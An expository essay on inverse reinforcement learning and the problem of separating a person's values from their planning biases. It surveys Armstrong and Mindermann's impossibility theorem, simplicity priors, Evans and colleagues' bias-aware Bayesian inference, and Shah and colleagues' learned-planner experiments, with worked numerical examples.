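Suppose the gym offers sessions of different lengths, and longer ones take more effort but bring the same benefit. A naive discounter with k = 1 buys a membership and exercises if the effort is less than 15. It buys a membership but goes home if the effort is between 15 and 18, and it doesn't buy one if the effort is higher. This pattern would be good evidence for naive discounting over exponential discounting, since an exponential discounter never leaves a membership unused. But an indifferent planner that returns the same three-part policy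 fits equally well. So does a greedy planner with a reward of 1 for exercising in short sessions, for going home before medium ones and for staying away from long ones. The pattern supports naive discounting only if the observer has already excluded such planners.

The same is true of Alice. To find out whether she wants money or Bob's affection, an observer would naturally watch her play a hand in which she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice, but point out that anyone who reasons about people this way is already making large assumptions about them, including that Alice wants the same thing in both hands.

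The problem does not arise only because the theorem allows so many strange planners. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, found it in a much narrower model of people who compare two answers from an AI system and choose the better one. In this model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing the second answer is

ℓ = η + βΔ,

where Δ is how much better the second answer really is, β is how much attention the person pays to the difference, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for a familiar format. Suppose people choose each answer half the time, so that ℓ = 0. The answers may be equally good. The second may also be better by 5 units, in a way that nobody notices (β = 0). Or it may be better by 5 units, with slight attention (β = 0.2) that a default in favour of the first answer (η = −1) cancels out. Collecting more choices gives a more precise estimate of ℓ, but it cannot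 separate the three quantities that produce it. Xing proves that this holds whatever method processes the choices.

### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

People usually deal with such problems by preferring simple explanations. For example, infinitely many curves fit any finite set of measurements, but scientists don't take most of them seriously. This preference for simplicity, or Occam's razor, seems like it should rule out an indifferent planner with a human lifetime of behaviour written into it. In *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever*, Armstrong says he initially hoped it would.

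Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(x) of an object x is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of x. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity, since no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. A simplicity prior gives more probability to objects with lower complexity, typically halving the probability for each additional bit of program length.

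The indifferent planner is complicated, because it contains the whole policy. But every compatible pair must contain enough information to produce the policy, so the comparison depends on how much each pair needs beyond that. Armstrong and Mindermann answer this with six basic operations:

1. Combine a planner with the zero reward function.
2. Combine a reward function with the greedy planner.
3. Run a planner on a reward function to obtain a policy.
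4. Put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function.
5. Turn a policy π into the indifferent planner p_π.
6. Turn a policy π into the reward function R_π.

Each can be written as a short program in an ordinary programming language. The greedy planner, for example, needs only a loop over the available actions that stores the best one so far.

Together, these operations convert any compatible pair into a degenerate one. Operation 3 gives the policy, operation 5 turns it into an indifferent planner, and operation 1 adds the zero reward. Operations 3, 6 and 2 produce the greedy pair in the same way, and operation 4 then negates it. Armstrong and Mindermann call a programming language c-reasonable if none of these three conversions, nor the sign flip alone, increases a pair's complexity by more than c bits.

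Proposition 7 follows almost immediately. Converting the simplest pair compatible with the observed policy into any of the three degenerate pairs adds at most c bits of complexity, so all three are within c bits of the minimum. For example, if the simplest pair takes a million bits and c is 200, none of the degenerate pairs takes more than 1,000,200 bits.

Proposition 8 covers the sign flip from (p, R) to (−p, −R). The flip adds at most c bits to the pair's complexity. Flipping again restores the original pair and also adds at most c bits, so the complexities of the two pairs differ by at most c bits.

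Both propositions have complete proofs, but Proposition 7 is still compatible with a prior that puts nearly all its probability on the right answer. Under a simplicity prior, a gap of c bits can be decisive even when c is small. If the two minus signs in a flipped pair add 20 bits, and each bit halves the probability, the flipped pair is about a million times less probable than the original. The NIPS reviewer raised a related concern about the submitted version, in which the constant might have been large and the number of pairs within its range grew exponentially with it.

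Proposition 8 does not determine which member of a flipped pair is simpler. Engineers often describe a controller as minimising a cost instead of maximising a reward. In a language designed for that convention, the extra minus signs may appear in the other member of the pair. If we chose the simpler member, notation would then determine whether we helped or harmed a person.

### The conjecture about reasonable pairs

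To conclude that a simplicity prior favours the wrong pair, Armstrong and Mindermann also need their Conjecture 9, which states that a planner-reward pair people would consider reasonable is not close to the minimum complexity. They describe their case for it as mostly qualitative, because a precise definition of "reasonable" would probably already solve the problem.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue that a reasonable pair of planner and reward function has to specify the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A reasonable pair would have to include why this effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine, and how strong it is for each person. The degenerate pairs need no such details. If the reward is always zero, no action can be a mistake. The greedy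 agent always takes the action with the highest reward, so it makes no mistakes either, while the negated greedy agent makes the same mistake at every step by taking the action with the lowest reward.

They also argue that the division into values and errors depends on who makes it. In Miller (1984), Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky (1974) found that people disagreed about which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If two competent judges who know the same policy can divide it differently, a particular division must contain information that the policy lacks.

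Philosophers and economists have long studied rationality without finding a simple rule that derives a person's preferences from their behaviour. The economic theory of revealed preference comes closest, but it assumes that people choose rationally, so it treats all their mistakes as things they wanted.

These are good reasons to think that a reasonable pair is complicated, but the conjecture requires it to be more complicated than its rivals. Human behaviour is also complicated, and the shortest way to generate it might be to write down the person's real reward function and real planner, then run the planner on the reward function. In that case, each degenerate pair would be slightly longer than the reasonable pair, because it would have to contain the reasonable pair to compute the policy, plus instructions for converting it into the degenerate form. Both propositions would still be true,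 and a simplicity prior could favour the right pair.

A defender of the conjecture can answer that a reasonable pair has to produce both the policy and a map of errors, which gives the reward the person loses through error in each situation. Its program must therefore be about as long as the shortest one that produces both, while the indifferent pair has to produce only the policy. The reasonable pair's program will be substantially longer unless some short program can compute the map of errors from the policy alone, and nobody has found one.

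Philosophers and economists have been looking for rules that people can actually apply, so their failure to find one is little evidence against the existence of a short but impractical rule. For example, "Find the shortest program that generates this policy, and read off its parts" is a short instruction, but no computer can carry it out in general, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity.

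Reading off the parts of the shortest program that generates a person's behaviour is the more doubtful step. That program would presumably describe something like a brain, with many interacting, unlabelled parts. In a talk on the result, Armstrong used a diagram of an agent in which knowledge and preferences both feed into the choice of action. Without the labels, the diagram fits equally well with the two swapped. Somebody would still have to decide which parts of the program an assistant should respect and which it should correct, and the program's length cannot determine that.

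Physicists can test how a theory divides the history of the world into initial conditions and laws. A degenerate theory could list every event in the initial conditions and leave the laws with nothing to explain, but physicists can set up new initial conditions and check whether the same laws still hold. An observer of one person sees one planner applied to one reward function, and cannot install another reward function to see how the planner responds. An experimenter can change the reward function of a simulated agent, which is one reason planted-bias experiments are so much easier than the problem they represent.

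### Changing the language or the measure

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and the right language can make anything simple. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives the example of a machine built to print one particular string whenever its input begins with 0. Half of all random inputs begin with 0, so this machine assigns the string a probability of at least one half, however complicated it is. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their informal conclusion is false in some languages, because a language could represent the reasonable pair by a single symbol and give every other pair an enormously long description.

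Nobody has found a neutral language to settle the matter. Müller tried to average over all machines, weighting each by how easily other machines can simulate it, but no stable set of weights exists. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) consider requiring a machine to have short translations to and from some reference machine, but conclude that this only moves the problem to the choice of reference machine.

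This objection hardly weakens Propositions 7 and 8, which require only that a few simple conversions have short programs. It matters more for the conjecture. A reasonable pair might well be simple in a language with short expressions for hunger, pride and procrastination, but whoever designed that language would have built in their own assumptions about people rather than deriving them from the behaviour.

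Another suggestion is to penalise programs for running slowly as well as for being long, since a brain has limited time to compute. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures, one that adds the running time to the length of the program and one that adds the logarithm of the running time. Neither measure excludes the indifferent pair, which takes only slightly longer to run than the policy. The greedy pair is slower, because it runs the policy once for each available action. But if planners may read the program that computes the reward function, the greedy planner can find the policy inside it and run it once. Armstrong and Mindermann only sketch the proof of this result.

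Limiting only the reward function's complexity would not rule out the indifferent pair, whose reward function is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity would not rule out the greedy pair. A rule that the two must be about equally complex could still be satisfied by using the indifferent pair in half of the states and the greedy pair in the other half.

Shah, introducing a repost of Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, notes that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity. Shah considers the proof suggestive, but says it does not clearly generalise to the complexity penalties that machine learning methods use in practice.

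### Biases that recur and biases that people would remove

A more promising way to separate biases from values is to look for the same bias in the pursuit of very different goals. A naive discounter may leave a gym membership unused, stop at a doughnut shop on the way to a café and start a paper too late. An observer could look for a single planner that explains all three behaviours, with a separate reward function for each task. If several planners fit, the observer could prefer the one that gives the simplest reward functions on new tasks.

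This method counts heavily against the indifferent and greedy pairs. An indifferent planner that stores the gym behaviour does not help predict what the agent will do about the paper. The greedy planner needs a new reward function for each task, listing the right action in every state, whereas a naive discounter needs only the task's costs and benefits. But the method does not rule out the sign flip, because the negated planner also carries over from task to task and −R is about as simple as R. To exclude it, the observer has to assume that people are closer to rational than to anti-rational, at least in simple tasks.

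The observer also has to assume that the reward function changes between tasks while the planner stays the same. If a person's whole life is one task with one reward function, the observer has nothing to compare. A tendency that stays the same across tasks can also be a value. Few people would call it a planning error when someone is consistently considerate at work, at home and in traffic. Recurrence separates what is constant in a person from what varies, but what is constant may include what they care about most.

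Defining a bias as something people would remove from themselves if they could do so safely fits the ordinary meaning of the word well, but it doesn't let us separate biases from values using behaviour alone. The gym member would probably accept a change that made them exercise and refuse one that made them stop caring about their health. A complete policy already includes how they would respond to every such offer and answer every question, so the degenerate pairs reproduce those responses too. If the member says "I wish I went more often", the greedy pair includes a reward for saying it.

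An observer who takes that sentence as a report of the member's values assumes that people usually know what they value and are honest about it. This assumption is sensible, but it has exceptions, such as when the member may be trying to please a doctor. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that people have blind spots about their own biases, and that the values they state change with the order of the questions.

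### How many assumptions an observer needs

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a value or an error and no amount of observation can supply them. People rely on these assumptions every day to judge each other's wishes and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. Since the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour alone.

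The theorem shows that an observer needs at least one such assumption, but not how many. In the comments on the reposted essay, one reader argued that a few obvious ones would be enough. The reader gave the example of a person who picks up a knife and makes a sandwich. An observer can already rule out that the person would have preferred to be stabbed, or did not care either way. Armstrong replied that any single reward function is easy to reject, but that a great many others remain, many of them simpler than the right one, and that excluding them all would take so much added information that the observer would in effect be writing the right reward function by hand. The reader was not convinced, and asked why the remaining harmful reward functions would not be a small and shrinking share of the total.

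Neither of them had a worked-out list of assumptions to test, but Armstrong is more hopeful elsewhere. In *other versions of no free lunch in value learning*, Armstrong guesses that a few assumptions will probably be enough, though perhaps more than some optimists believe. After the talk, Daniel Filan objected that something in the head has to do more than affect decisions to count as a real preference. Armstrong agreed, and said that even loose assumptions about an agent's structure eliminate a huge number of possibilities, though nowhere near enough. Armstrong hopes that a modest set of starting assumptions would let a machine use the psychological literature, where researchers have already recorded many judgements about which human tendencies are biases.

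## Inferring values and biases together from a fixed list of biases

Evans and colleagues supply the missing assumption about the planner by listing, before they look at any behaviour, which biases an agent may have and how strong each may be. They then combine every bias on the list with every candidate reward function and calculate how well each combination explains what the agent did. This gives a joint estimate of the agent's values, beliefs and biases.

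### A prior over whole agents

In this method an agent is a tuple, an ordered set of five components:

θ = (p, U, Y, k, β)

Here p is the agent's initial belief about the state of the world and U is its reward function. Y is its type: a non-discounter, a naive discounter or a sophisticated discounter. The constant k sets how steeply it discounts, and β sets how noisy its choices are. U holds the values, and the other four components make up the planner. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each tuple after a sequence of actions:

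P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

The first term on the right is the probability that agent θ would have chosen each observed action in turn. For the prior P(θ), Evans and colleagues treat the components of θ as independent, each uniform over a bounded range. They then replace each range with a grid of values and evaluate every combination, a procedure known as enumeration. The result is exact for the chosen grid, but the number of combinations grows quickly as components are added. Ten values for each of five components make 100,000 agents, and a sixth component makes a million.

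The gym problem shows the calculation on a small scale. Suppose an observer sees someone buy a membership and then go home, and knows that k = 1 and β = 3. The observer doesn't know the person's type, or whether the later benefit of exercise is worth 10, 30 or 50 to them. That leaves nine possible agents, which would behave as observed with these probabilities:

| Later benefit | Non-discounter | Naive | Sophisticated |
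|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| 30 | almost 0 | 0.907 | 0.059 |
| 50 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

If the benefit is 10, exercise isn't worth the effort for any type, and the person could only have bought the membership through a random slip. If it is 50, every type would almost certainly have exercised after buying. Under a uniform prior, the observer divides each entry by the total of 1.108. The naive agent with a benefit of 30 gets a probability of 82 per cent, and the observer is 87 per cent sure that the person values fitness enough for the membership to be worthwhile. An observer whose list contained only the non-discounter would instead be almost certain that the benefit is 10 and the person should never have joined.

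### Two walks to lunch

Evans and colleagues demonstrate their method on the grid of streets with two identical doughnut shops, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, an online book by Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues, gives the layout in code. The nearer doughnut shop is four moves from the start and the farther one is five. The café is seven moves away by a street that passes beside the farther doughnut shop, or nine by a street that avoids it.

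One set of rewards can produce both of the paths that the method has to explain. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 on arrival and −10 a step later, and a meal at the café is worth −10 on arrival and 20 a step later. Without discounting, the café is worth 10 and a doughnut is worth 0. With k = 1, and ignoring the small penalty for walking, the café by the short route is worth −10/8 + 20/9 = 0.97 at the start, and the nearer doughnut shop is worth 10/5 − 10/6 = 0.33. The naive agent therefore sets off for the café. After four moves it is next to the farther doughnut shop, where a doughnut is worth 10/2 − 10/3 = 1.67 and the café is worth only −10/4 + 20/5 = 1.5, so it goes into the doughnut shop.

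The sophisticated agent foresees this. It can choose between the long route to the café, worth −10/10 + 20/11 = 0.82, and the nearer doughnut shop, still worth 0.33, so it takes the long route.

The observer sees only the naive agent's path, which is an odd route for someone who just wanted a doughnut, because an identical shop was closer. If the agent is a naive discounter and the other rewards are as above, the later reward from the café must be between about 14 and 21. With a lower reward, the agent would have gone straight to the nearer doughnut shop, and with a higher one it would have resisted the farther shop. Similarly, in Evans and colleagues' posterior, either the agent is very noisy, or it is naive and values the café more than the doughnut shop, but not too much more.

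A sophisticated agent's detour sets similar limits on the café's value. The café must be worth the longer walk, but not so valuable that the agent could have trusted itself to reach it by the short route.

### A closed noodle shop

So far the observer has assumed that the agent knows which restaurants are open. Evans and colleagues drop this assumption and suppose the noodle shop is closed. The detour runs past the noodle shop, and from there the quickest way to the café is to continue up the same street. The path therefore fits someone who wanted noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the café just as well as it fits someone avoiding doughnuts.

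These explanations lead to different recommendations for the next lunch, and the posterior includes both. Among agents with a strong prior belief that the shop is open, those that value noodles highly explain the path best, since only they would have walked there. Among agents that believe the shop is closed, the value of noodles doesn't affect the path, so the observer learns nothing about it. The observer's conclusions about one component depend on another, and estimating each separately would hide this.

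### Doughnuts twice, the café once

In a third example, the same agent eats lunch at the doughnut chain twice and at the café once, taking the long detour on the café visit. A model that doesn't allow for time inconsistency infers that the agent prefers doughnuts and has to treat the café visit as noise, which makes its predictions of later choices very uncertain.

Evans and colleagues' model assigns a probability of 0.59, plus or minus 0.05, to the agent preferring the café. If the agent is sophisticated, the detour is strong evidence that it wanted the café enough to walk further, and temptation can explain the two doughnuts. The probability rises further if the prior makes very noisy agents less likely, because noise is the main competing explanation.

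A probability of 0.59 is only slightly better than even odds, so the example would not justify much confidence about this agent. It does show that counting choices can lead to the wrong conclusion. The probability also depends partly on how much noise the prior allows, which cannot be determined from the three lunches.

### Human judges as the standard

To check these inferences, Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the same paths. They reasoned that people are good at working out what others want in simple, familiar situations.

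In the first experiment, 120 people saw either the naive path or the detour. They knew that the agent had accurate information, and they had already seen two episodes in which it appeared to prefer the café. They rated four explanations from 1 to 3, including a wish for variety and a liking for long walks. The highest-rated explanation for the naive path was that the agent gave in to temptation, and for the detour, that it avoided temptation. This is a fairly easy test of the idea, because the earlier episodes had already suggested what the agent valued. Evans and colleagues had also chosen the four explanations from the most frequent ones in a pilot study, so participants did not have to think of temptation themselves.

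The second experiment removed both kinds of help. Participants saw no earlier episodes, did not know whether the agent was well informed, and wrote explanations in their own words. Thirty-one people explained the naive path and 40 explained the detour. They cited false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, though some did mention temptation, and one wrote that it "was too much to fight". For the naive path, people suggested that the agent did not know the nearer doughnut shop was open, or liked the farther one better. For the detour, they suggested that the agent wrongly believed the noodle shop was open.

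Evans and colleagues translated each kind of explanation into a condition on the tuple. For example, they represented the false belief that the noodle shop is open as a prior probability above 0.85 that it is open. They then compared how probable the observed path was under each condition. For both paths, the three highest-scoring explanations were the same for the model and the participants, and time inconsistency ranked below false beliefs and preferences for both.

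The model gives time inconsistency a low score because few time-inconsistent agents would take these exact paths. In the worked example above, a naive agent takes them only if the café's later reward lies between 14 and 21. If the prior spread that reward evenly from 0 to 40, only about one naive agent in six would take them. A much larger share of the agents that simply prefer the farther doughnut shop would walk to it.

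In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54 per cent inferred a preference for the café, close to the model's 59 per cent. Evans and colleagues describe this as a majority, but their margin of error is 7 points, so the result could reflect an even split. It is evidence against the idea that people simply equate the most frequent choice with the preferred one, but weaker evidence that they reason as the model does, since people who were guessing would also divide about evenly.

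None of these experiments tests whether the method recovers a planted reward function. Evans and colleagues constructed a few paths by hand and compared the model's explanations with those of human judges. They did not generate behaviour from many agents with known rewards and count how often the model recovered those rewards. The agent on the screen had no true preferences to check the explanations against, so the model and the judges could have agreed on a mistake. Their agreement does suggest that the list contains biases people use to explain each other's behaviour, which is useful if the aim is to give a machine the assumptions human observers share. Evans and colleagues name finding an alternative to human judgement as a priority for further work.

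### Adding myopia to the list

People plan badly in other ways besides hyperbolic discounting and false beliefs. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Owain Evans* lists a companion workshop paper, *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents* (2015). The online book extends the tuple to agents with limited foresight by adding a whole number C, which limits how far ahead the agent looks.

The limit of C steps can apply to rewards or to learning. A reward-myopic agent considers only rewards within the next C steps, like Chan and colleagues' short-horizon agent. An update-myopic agent considers all future rewards but assumes that it will stop learning after C steps. Suppose one of two distant restaurants is excellent and the other is bad, and the agent can tell which is which only by walking up to them. If the walk takes longer than C steps, the update-myopic agent sees no point in going,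 because it expects that it still won't be able to tell them apart when it arrives.

Myopia changes what an observer should infer when an agent does not explore. In one of the book's examples, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. The first always gives chocolate. The second gives either champagne every time or nothing every time, and the agent believes there is a 30 per cent chance that it gives champagne. Champagne has a utility of 20 for the agent. The observer sees the agent choose chocolate and wants to infer how much the agent likes it.

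If the agent plans optimally, the answer depends on how many choices it has left. Let c be the value of chocolate and n the number of choices. Trying the second option first is worth 0.3 × 20n + 0.7 × (n − 1)c, because the agent can return to chocolate if it finds nothing. Choosing chocolate every time is worth nc. The agent therefore stays with chocolate only if

c > 6n / (0.3n + 0.7).

An optimal planner stays with chocolate only if c exceeds 9.2 with two choices left, or 15.9 with nine. But an agent that looks only one step ahead stays with chocolate whenever c is more than 6, however many choices remain. An observer who assumes optimal planning will therefore infer that such an agent values chocolate more highly the more choices remain. The book's model gives a lower estimate when it allows for myopia.

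The book makes the same comparison with an example of procrastination. An agent has ten days to do a task that takes 1 unit of effort and brings a reward a day later, and each day of waiting reduces the reward by 0.1. The agent waits until the last moment and then does the work. Just before that, a model that assumes noisy optimal planning gives last-minute work a probability of 0.005, because it has inferred that the agent doesn't care about the reward. A model that also allows naive discounting gives it a probability of about 0.2.

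A naive agent with k = 2 and a reward of 4 behaves this way. On the first day, working immediately is worth −1 + 4/3 = 0.33 and working the next day is worth −1/3 + 3.9/5 = 0.45, so the agent waits. Similar comparisons lead it to keep waiting until the last opportunity, when the reward has shrunk to 3.2. Working is then worth −1 + 3.2/3 = 0.07, slightly more than not working, so it works. The optimal model can explain this only if the agent valued the reward all along and was extremely noisy. Under the discounting model, the estimated reward rises and the estimated noise hardly changes.

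A longer list also makes it more likely that two of its entries explain the same behaviour. Gabaix and Laibson argue that people who are perfectly patient but can't forecast the future clearly will act as if they discount it. An observer whose list includes both impatience and poor foresight may be unable to tell which one explains the behaviour. Economists have usually treated impatience as part of a person's preferences, so the choice between them can change what the observer thinks the person values.

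Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2024), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, applied joint inference to real human behaviour. They treat a person as running a planning algorithm that stops early, and infer the stopping point together with the person's goal. This method matched or outperformed a Boltzmann model in tasks that included inferring destinations from routes and predicting chess moves. The inferred stopping points also correlated with the players' skill, which is good evidence that they measure something real about planning. However, predicting a chess move does not require the observer to discover an unknown value.

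### Recovering planted biases when the reward is known

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* provides the test that the restaurant experiments lack, but for biases only. Its simulated drivers have limited attention. Before each trip, a driver selects a set of objects to attend to and then plans as if nothing else were on the road. The probability of selecting a set C is proportional to

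exp(V(C) − |C| + H(C)),

where V(C) is how well the resulting plan would really turn out, |C| is the number of objects in the set, and H(C) is the planted bias. In the simpler of its two environments, H(C) adds a fixed weight for each ice patch, traffic cone or parked car in the set. A negative weight makes the driver tend to overlook that kind of object.

The experimenters created 1,000 drivers with weights between −50 and 50 and gave the learner 125 trajectories from each. The learner recovered the weights for ice and cones well, but not the weight for parked cars. Suppose noticing a parked car turns a crash, worth −100, into a safe arrival, worth 100. Noticing it then raises the exponent by 199, after subtracting 1 for attending to one object. A weight of −50 reduces this to 149 and a weight of 50 raises it to 249, but in both cases the driver is practically certain to notice the car,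 so the learner can't tell the two drivers apart by their behavior. Hitting a cone lowers the reward by only 10, so a strong bias against noticing cones does affect the driving visibly.

The larger test used a realistic simulator with ten traffic scenes from the Waymo Open Dataset, a collection of recorded journeys. Each simulated driver attended to one other vehicle, and three weights determined how the choice of vehicle depended on its position, direction and approach. For each of 215 sets of weights, the learner received 80 nine-second trajectories, or about 12 minutes of driving, and reliably recovered all three weights. The estimates were worse with less data and improved little with more.

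The experimenters knew the drivers' true biases, so they could check that the learner had recovered them. But the learner was given the drivers' reward function and told which three biases to look for. It had to estimate three numbers in a planner whose form was also given, from behaviour that the same model had generated. The experiment therefore shows that 12 minutes of driving can be enough to measure a bias when the driver's goals are known. It does not test whether a learner can separate the bias from the goals. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) report a similar success in *More than Irrational*. They simulated agents whose memories fade as they navigate, and recovered the planted memory limits from fewer than 100 steps.

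The attention experiments also tested whether an unusual reward could explain the same driving without the bias. The experimenters fitted a standard IRL model to a driver that tended to overlook ice. They gave the model the true reward function, allowed a bonus for driving on ice, and adjusted the noise and the discount factor to fit. The best fit was still poor. The original driver crossed two ice patches about equally often, while the fitted one crossed the first, largely avoided the second and sometimes failed to reach the goal. This result is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which allows any reward function. The experimenters allowed only a few simple bonuses, and with that restriction the behaviour was evidence against the wrong planner.

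### What the list leaves out

Evans and colleagues' method avoids the theorem in a similar way. Their list contains no indifferent planner that follows a fixed route to lunch whatever the rewards. It also excludes the greedy pair, because its reward functions assign values to restaurants and a penalty to walking, so they cannot reward each turn the agent took. The prior excludes the sign flip by ruling out negative β. An agent with every reward reversed and β = −3 would make the same choices as the original agent with β = 3.

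The inference in the gym example depends heavily on leaving that one agent out. Adding it gives the naive discounter with a benefit of 30 and its sign flip a probability of 45 per cent each, and no further observation could distinguish between them.

It is hard to know when such a list is complete. *What are biases anyway* describes an attempt to construct toy agents with preferences and biases. There turned out to be many ways to do this, none of them very universal. The word "bias" covers several kinds of thing, so a list that varies only beliefs, discounting and noise may lack the kind of error a person makes. The calculation alone does not reveal this omission, because the probabilities of the listed agents add up to one whether or not the right agent is among them. The method therefore assumes that the agent's true planner is on the list, which observed behaviour cannot establish.

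## Learning the planner from data

Shah and colleagues tried to do without a list of biases. They modelled the demonstrator's planner as a neural network, a flexible function with many adjustable numbers called weights, and fitted the weights to the demonstrator's behaviour. They expected this to recover rewards better than assuming the wrong planner would.

The planner takes two inputs, a reward function and a world model. The world model is everything in the MDP except the reward function, so one planner can work in many environments.

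### Assumptions in place of a list

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to a network that can represent almost any planner, so Shah and colleagues had to assume throughout that the demonstrator plans in the same way in sufficiently similar environments. Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, told Filan (2020) in an interview that this assumption has no obvious formal statement, because a planner that follows a different rule in every environment is technically still one planner. The code implements the assumption by using a single network to account for the behaviour in every grid. Shah relies on the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions, which a small penalty on large weights strengthens.

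Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people may have different rules of thumb for different kinds of task. People also improve with practice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier methods for learning a person's suboptimality treat the person's policy as fixed over time. A student who has missed one deadline may start the next paper earlier, and a learner that assumes an unchanging planner could wrongly infer that the student now wants to finish early.

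Using one planner everywhere does not exclude the sign flip, so the learner needs a further assumption. Shah and colleagues tried two, separately:

- **Near-optimality:** the demonstrator's planner is close to the optimal one.
- **Known rewards:** the learner knows the demonstrator's reward function for some of the tasks.

They do not define "close", but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) shows one way to do so. For each demonstrator, the user specifies ε, the most reward that demonstrator could be losing, and the method keeps every reward function under which the observed behaviour loses at most ε.

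In the gym example, the user's choice of ε determines whether the method keeps the true reward function. The naive discounter who buys a membership and goes home collects −1 when it could have collected 13, a loss of 14. If the user sets ε at 5, the method discards the true reward function and keeps the negated one, under which an unused membership is the best possible outcome and the loss is zero. Assuming near-optimality therefore rules out the negated reward function only for demonstrators who do plan well.

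It is hard to know a person's rewards. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets, because two tickets give twice the chance of the prize and should be worth exactly twice as much as one. But this assumes that people handle probabilities rationally, which is one of the things the learner is supposed to infer.

### A network that plans

Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network (VIN), which Tamar and colleagues introduced in 2016. Its layers perform an approximate Bellman update on a grid.

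Suppose a move north succeeds with probability 0.8 and slips to either side with probability 0.1 each. To find the expected value of moving north from a square, the planner adds 0.8 times the value of the square above, 0.1 times the value of the square to the left and 0.1 times the value of the square to the right. The same three weights apply everywhere on an open grid. Taking the same weighted sum around every square is called a convolution, a standard operation in networks that process images. The VIN has one set of weights for each action. After each convolution, it takes the highest value over the actions, as the Bellman update does. Shah and colleagues' network performed these two steps ten times.

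The experimenter doesn't fix these weights, so the network can learn a bias by changing them. If the weights for moving north become 0.97, 0.015 and 0.015, the network plans like an overconfident demonstrator.

Shah told Filan that ten repetitions were probably too few for the network to plan optimally in these grids. An early version also performed badly because the network could not represent value iteration. Shah discovered this by working out the necessary weights by hand, then added a convolutional layer to the part that processes rewards. The learned planners then worked much better.

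Filan asked why Shah had not set the weights by hand. The network with hand-set weights usually chose the right move but gave the moves nearly equal values, such as 3.3 for the best and 3.25 for another. If the network turns values into probabilities by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, it gives the better of those two moves a probability of only 51 per cent, so it predicts an optimal demonstrator poorly.

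The network also limits which biases the learner can discover. Filan objected that many human biases are mistakes about the state of the world, whereas this learner assumes the demonstrator's world model is accurate. Shah replied that a planner can include such a mistake by replacing the true model with a false one before it plans. But in these grids the chance of slipping was always the same, so the network had to learn only one distorted transition rule, not how a person misreads each new situation.

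### Two ways to train it

Training adjusts numbers step by step to reduce a loss, which here is higher when the network gives a low probability to the demonstrator's actions. Because every operation in a VIN is differentiable, the learner can calculate how a small change in any weight, or in the reward of any square, would affect the loss. It can therefore hold the rewards fixed and train the planner, hold the planner fixed and train the rewards, or train both together.

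The known-rewards method, Algorithm 1 in the paper, has two stages. The learner first trains the planner on tasks with known rewards, so that the planner has to fit any systematic error in the demonstrator's behaviour. It then freezes the planner and adjusts the rewards for the remaining tasks until the planner reproduces the demonstrator's behaviour on them.

The joint method, Algorithm 2, uses near-optimality instead:

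1. Generate random grids and rewards, and compute optimal policies for them.
2. Train the network to imitate those optimal policies.
3. Hold this planner fixed and infer a first estimate of the demonstrator's rewards.
4. Starting from that planner and those rewards, train both together on the demonstrator's behaviour.

In the last step, the learner can depart from optimal planning if this improves its predictions. Nothing in the loss keeps the planner near its starting point, and how far it moves depends on the number and size of the training steps. Filan suggested penalising distance from the optimal weights, which would make the strength of the assumption explicit. Shah agreed this seemed better and said initialisation was just the first approach that came to mind.

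### Twelve demonstrators

Shah and colleagues tested both methods on the 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded squares. The twelve demonstrators were the optimal agent, the five biased ones and a noisy version of each. Each method received 8,000 policies from the demonstrator. For the known-rewards method, 7,000 came with their rewards, and the learner had to infer the other 1,000. The joint method had no known rewards, but it also used 7,000 simulated optimal policies for its starting point. The results are averages over ten random seeds.

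For comparison, they trained the same network on simulated demonstrators that were either optimal or Boltzmann-rational, froze it, and used it to infer rewards. These versions assume a planner instead of learning the real demonstrator's. Because the versions share the same network, any difference in scores comes from the assumption rather than the network's inaccuracy.

The table gives each method's percentage of the maximum true reward. The last two columns average the paper's results for the six demonstrators without noise and the six with it.

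| Method | All twelve | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network assuming optimality | 67.0% | 86.6% | 47.4% |
| Network assuming Boltzmann noise | 79.7% | 74.6% | 84.8% |
| Known rewards (Algorithm 1) | 89.5% | 86.6% | 92.5% |
| Joint training from an optimal start (Algorithm 2) | 86.4% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Joint training without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner assuming optimality | 71.9% | 95.8% | 48.1% |

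Both learning methods beat both fixed assumptions on average, as Shah and colleagues had predicted. But the columns show that the benefit comes mostly from handling noise. For the six demonstrators without noise, assuming optimality does as well as learning the planner, even though five of them have a planted bias. This is partly because the score depends mainly on finding the best square in each grid, which most of the biased demonstrators still reveal.

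A learner that chose between the two assumptions based only on whether the demonstrator was noisy would average 85.7 per cent. Joint training gets 86.4 per cent without that information. This robustness is useful, but it is little evidence that the network learned the particular biases.

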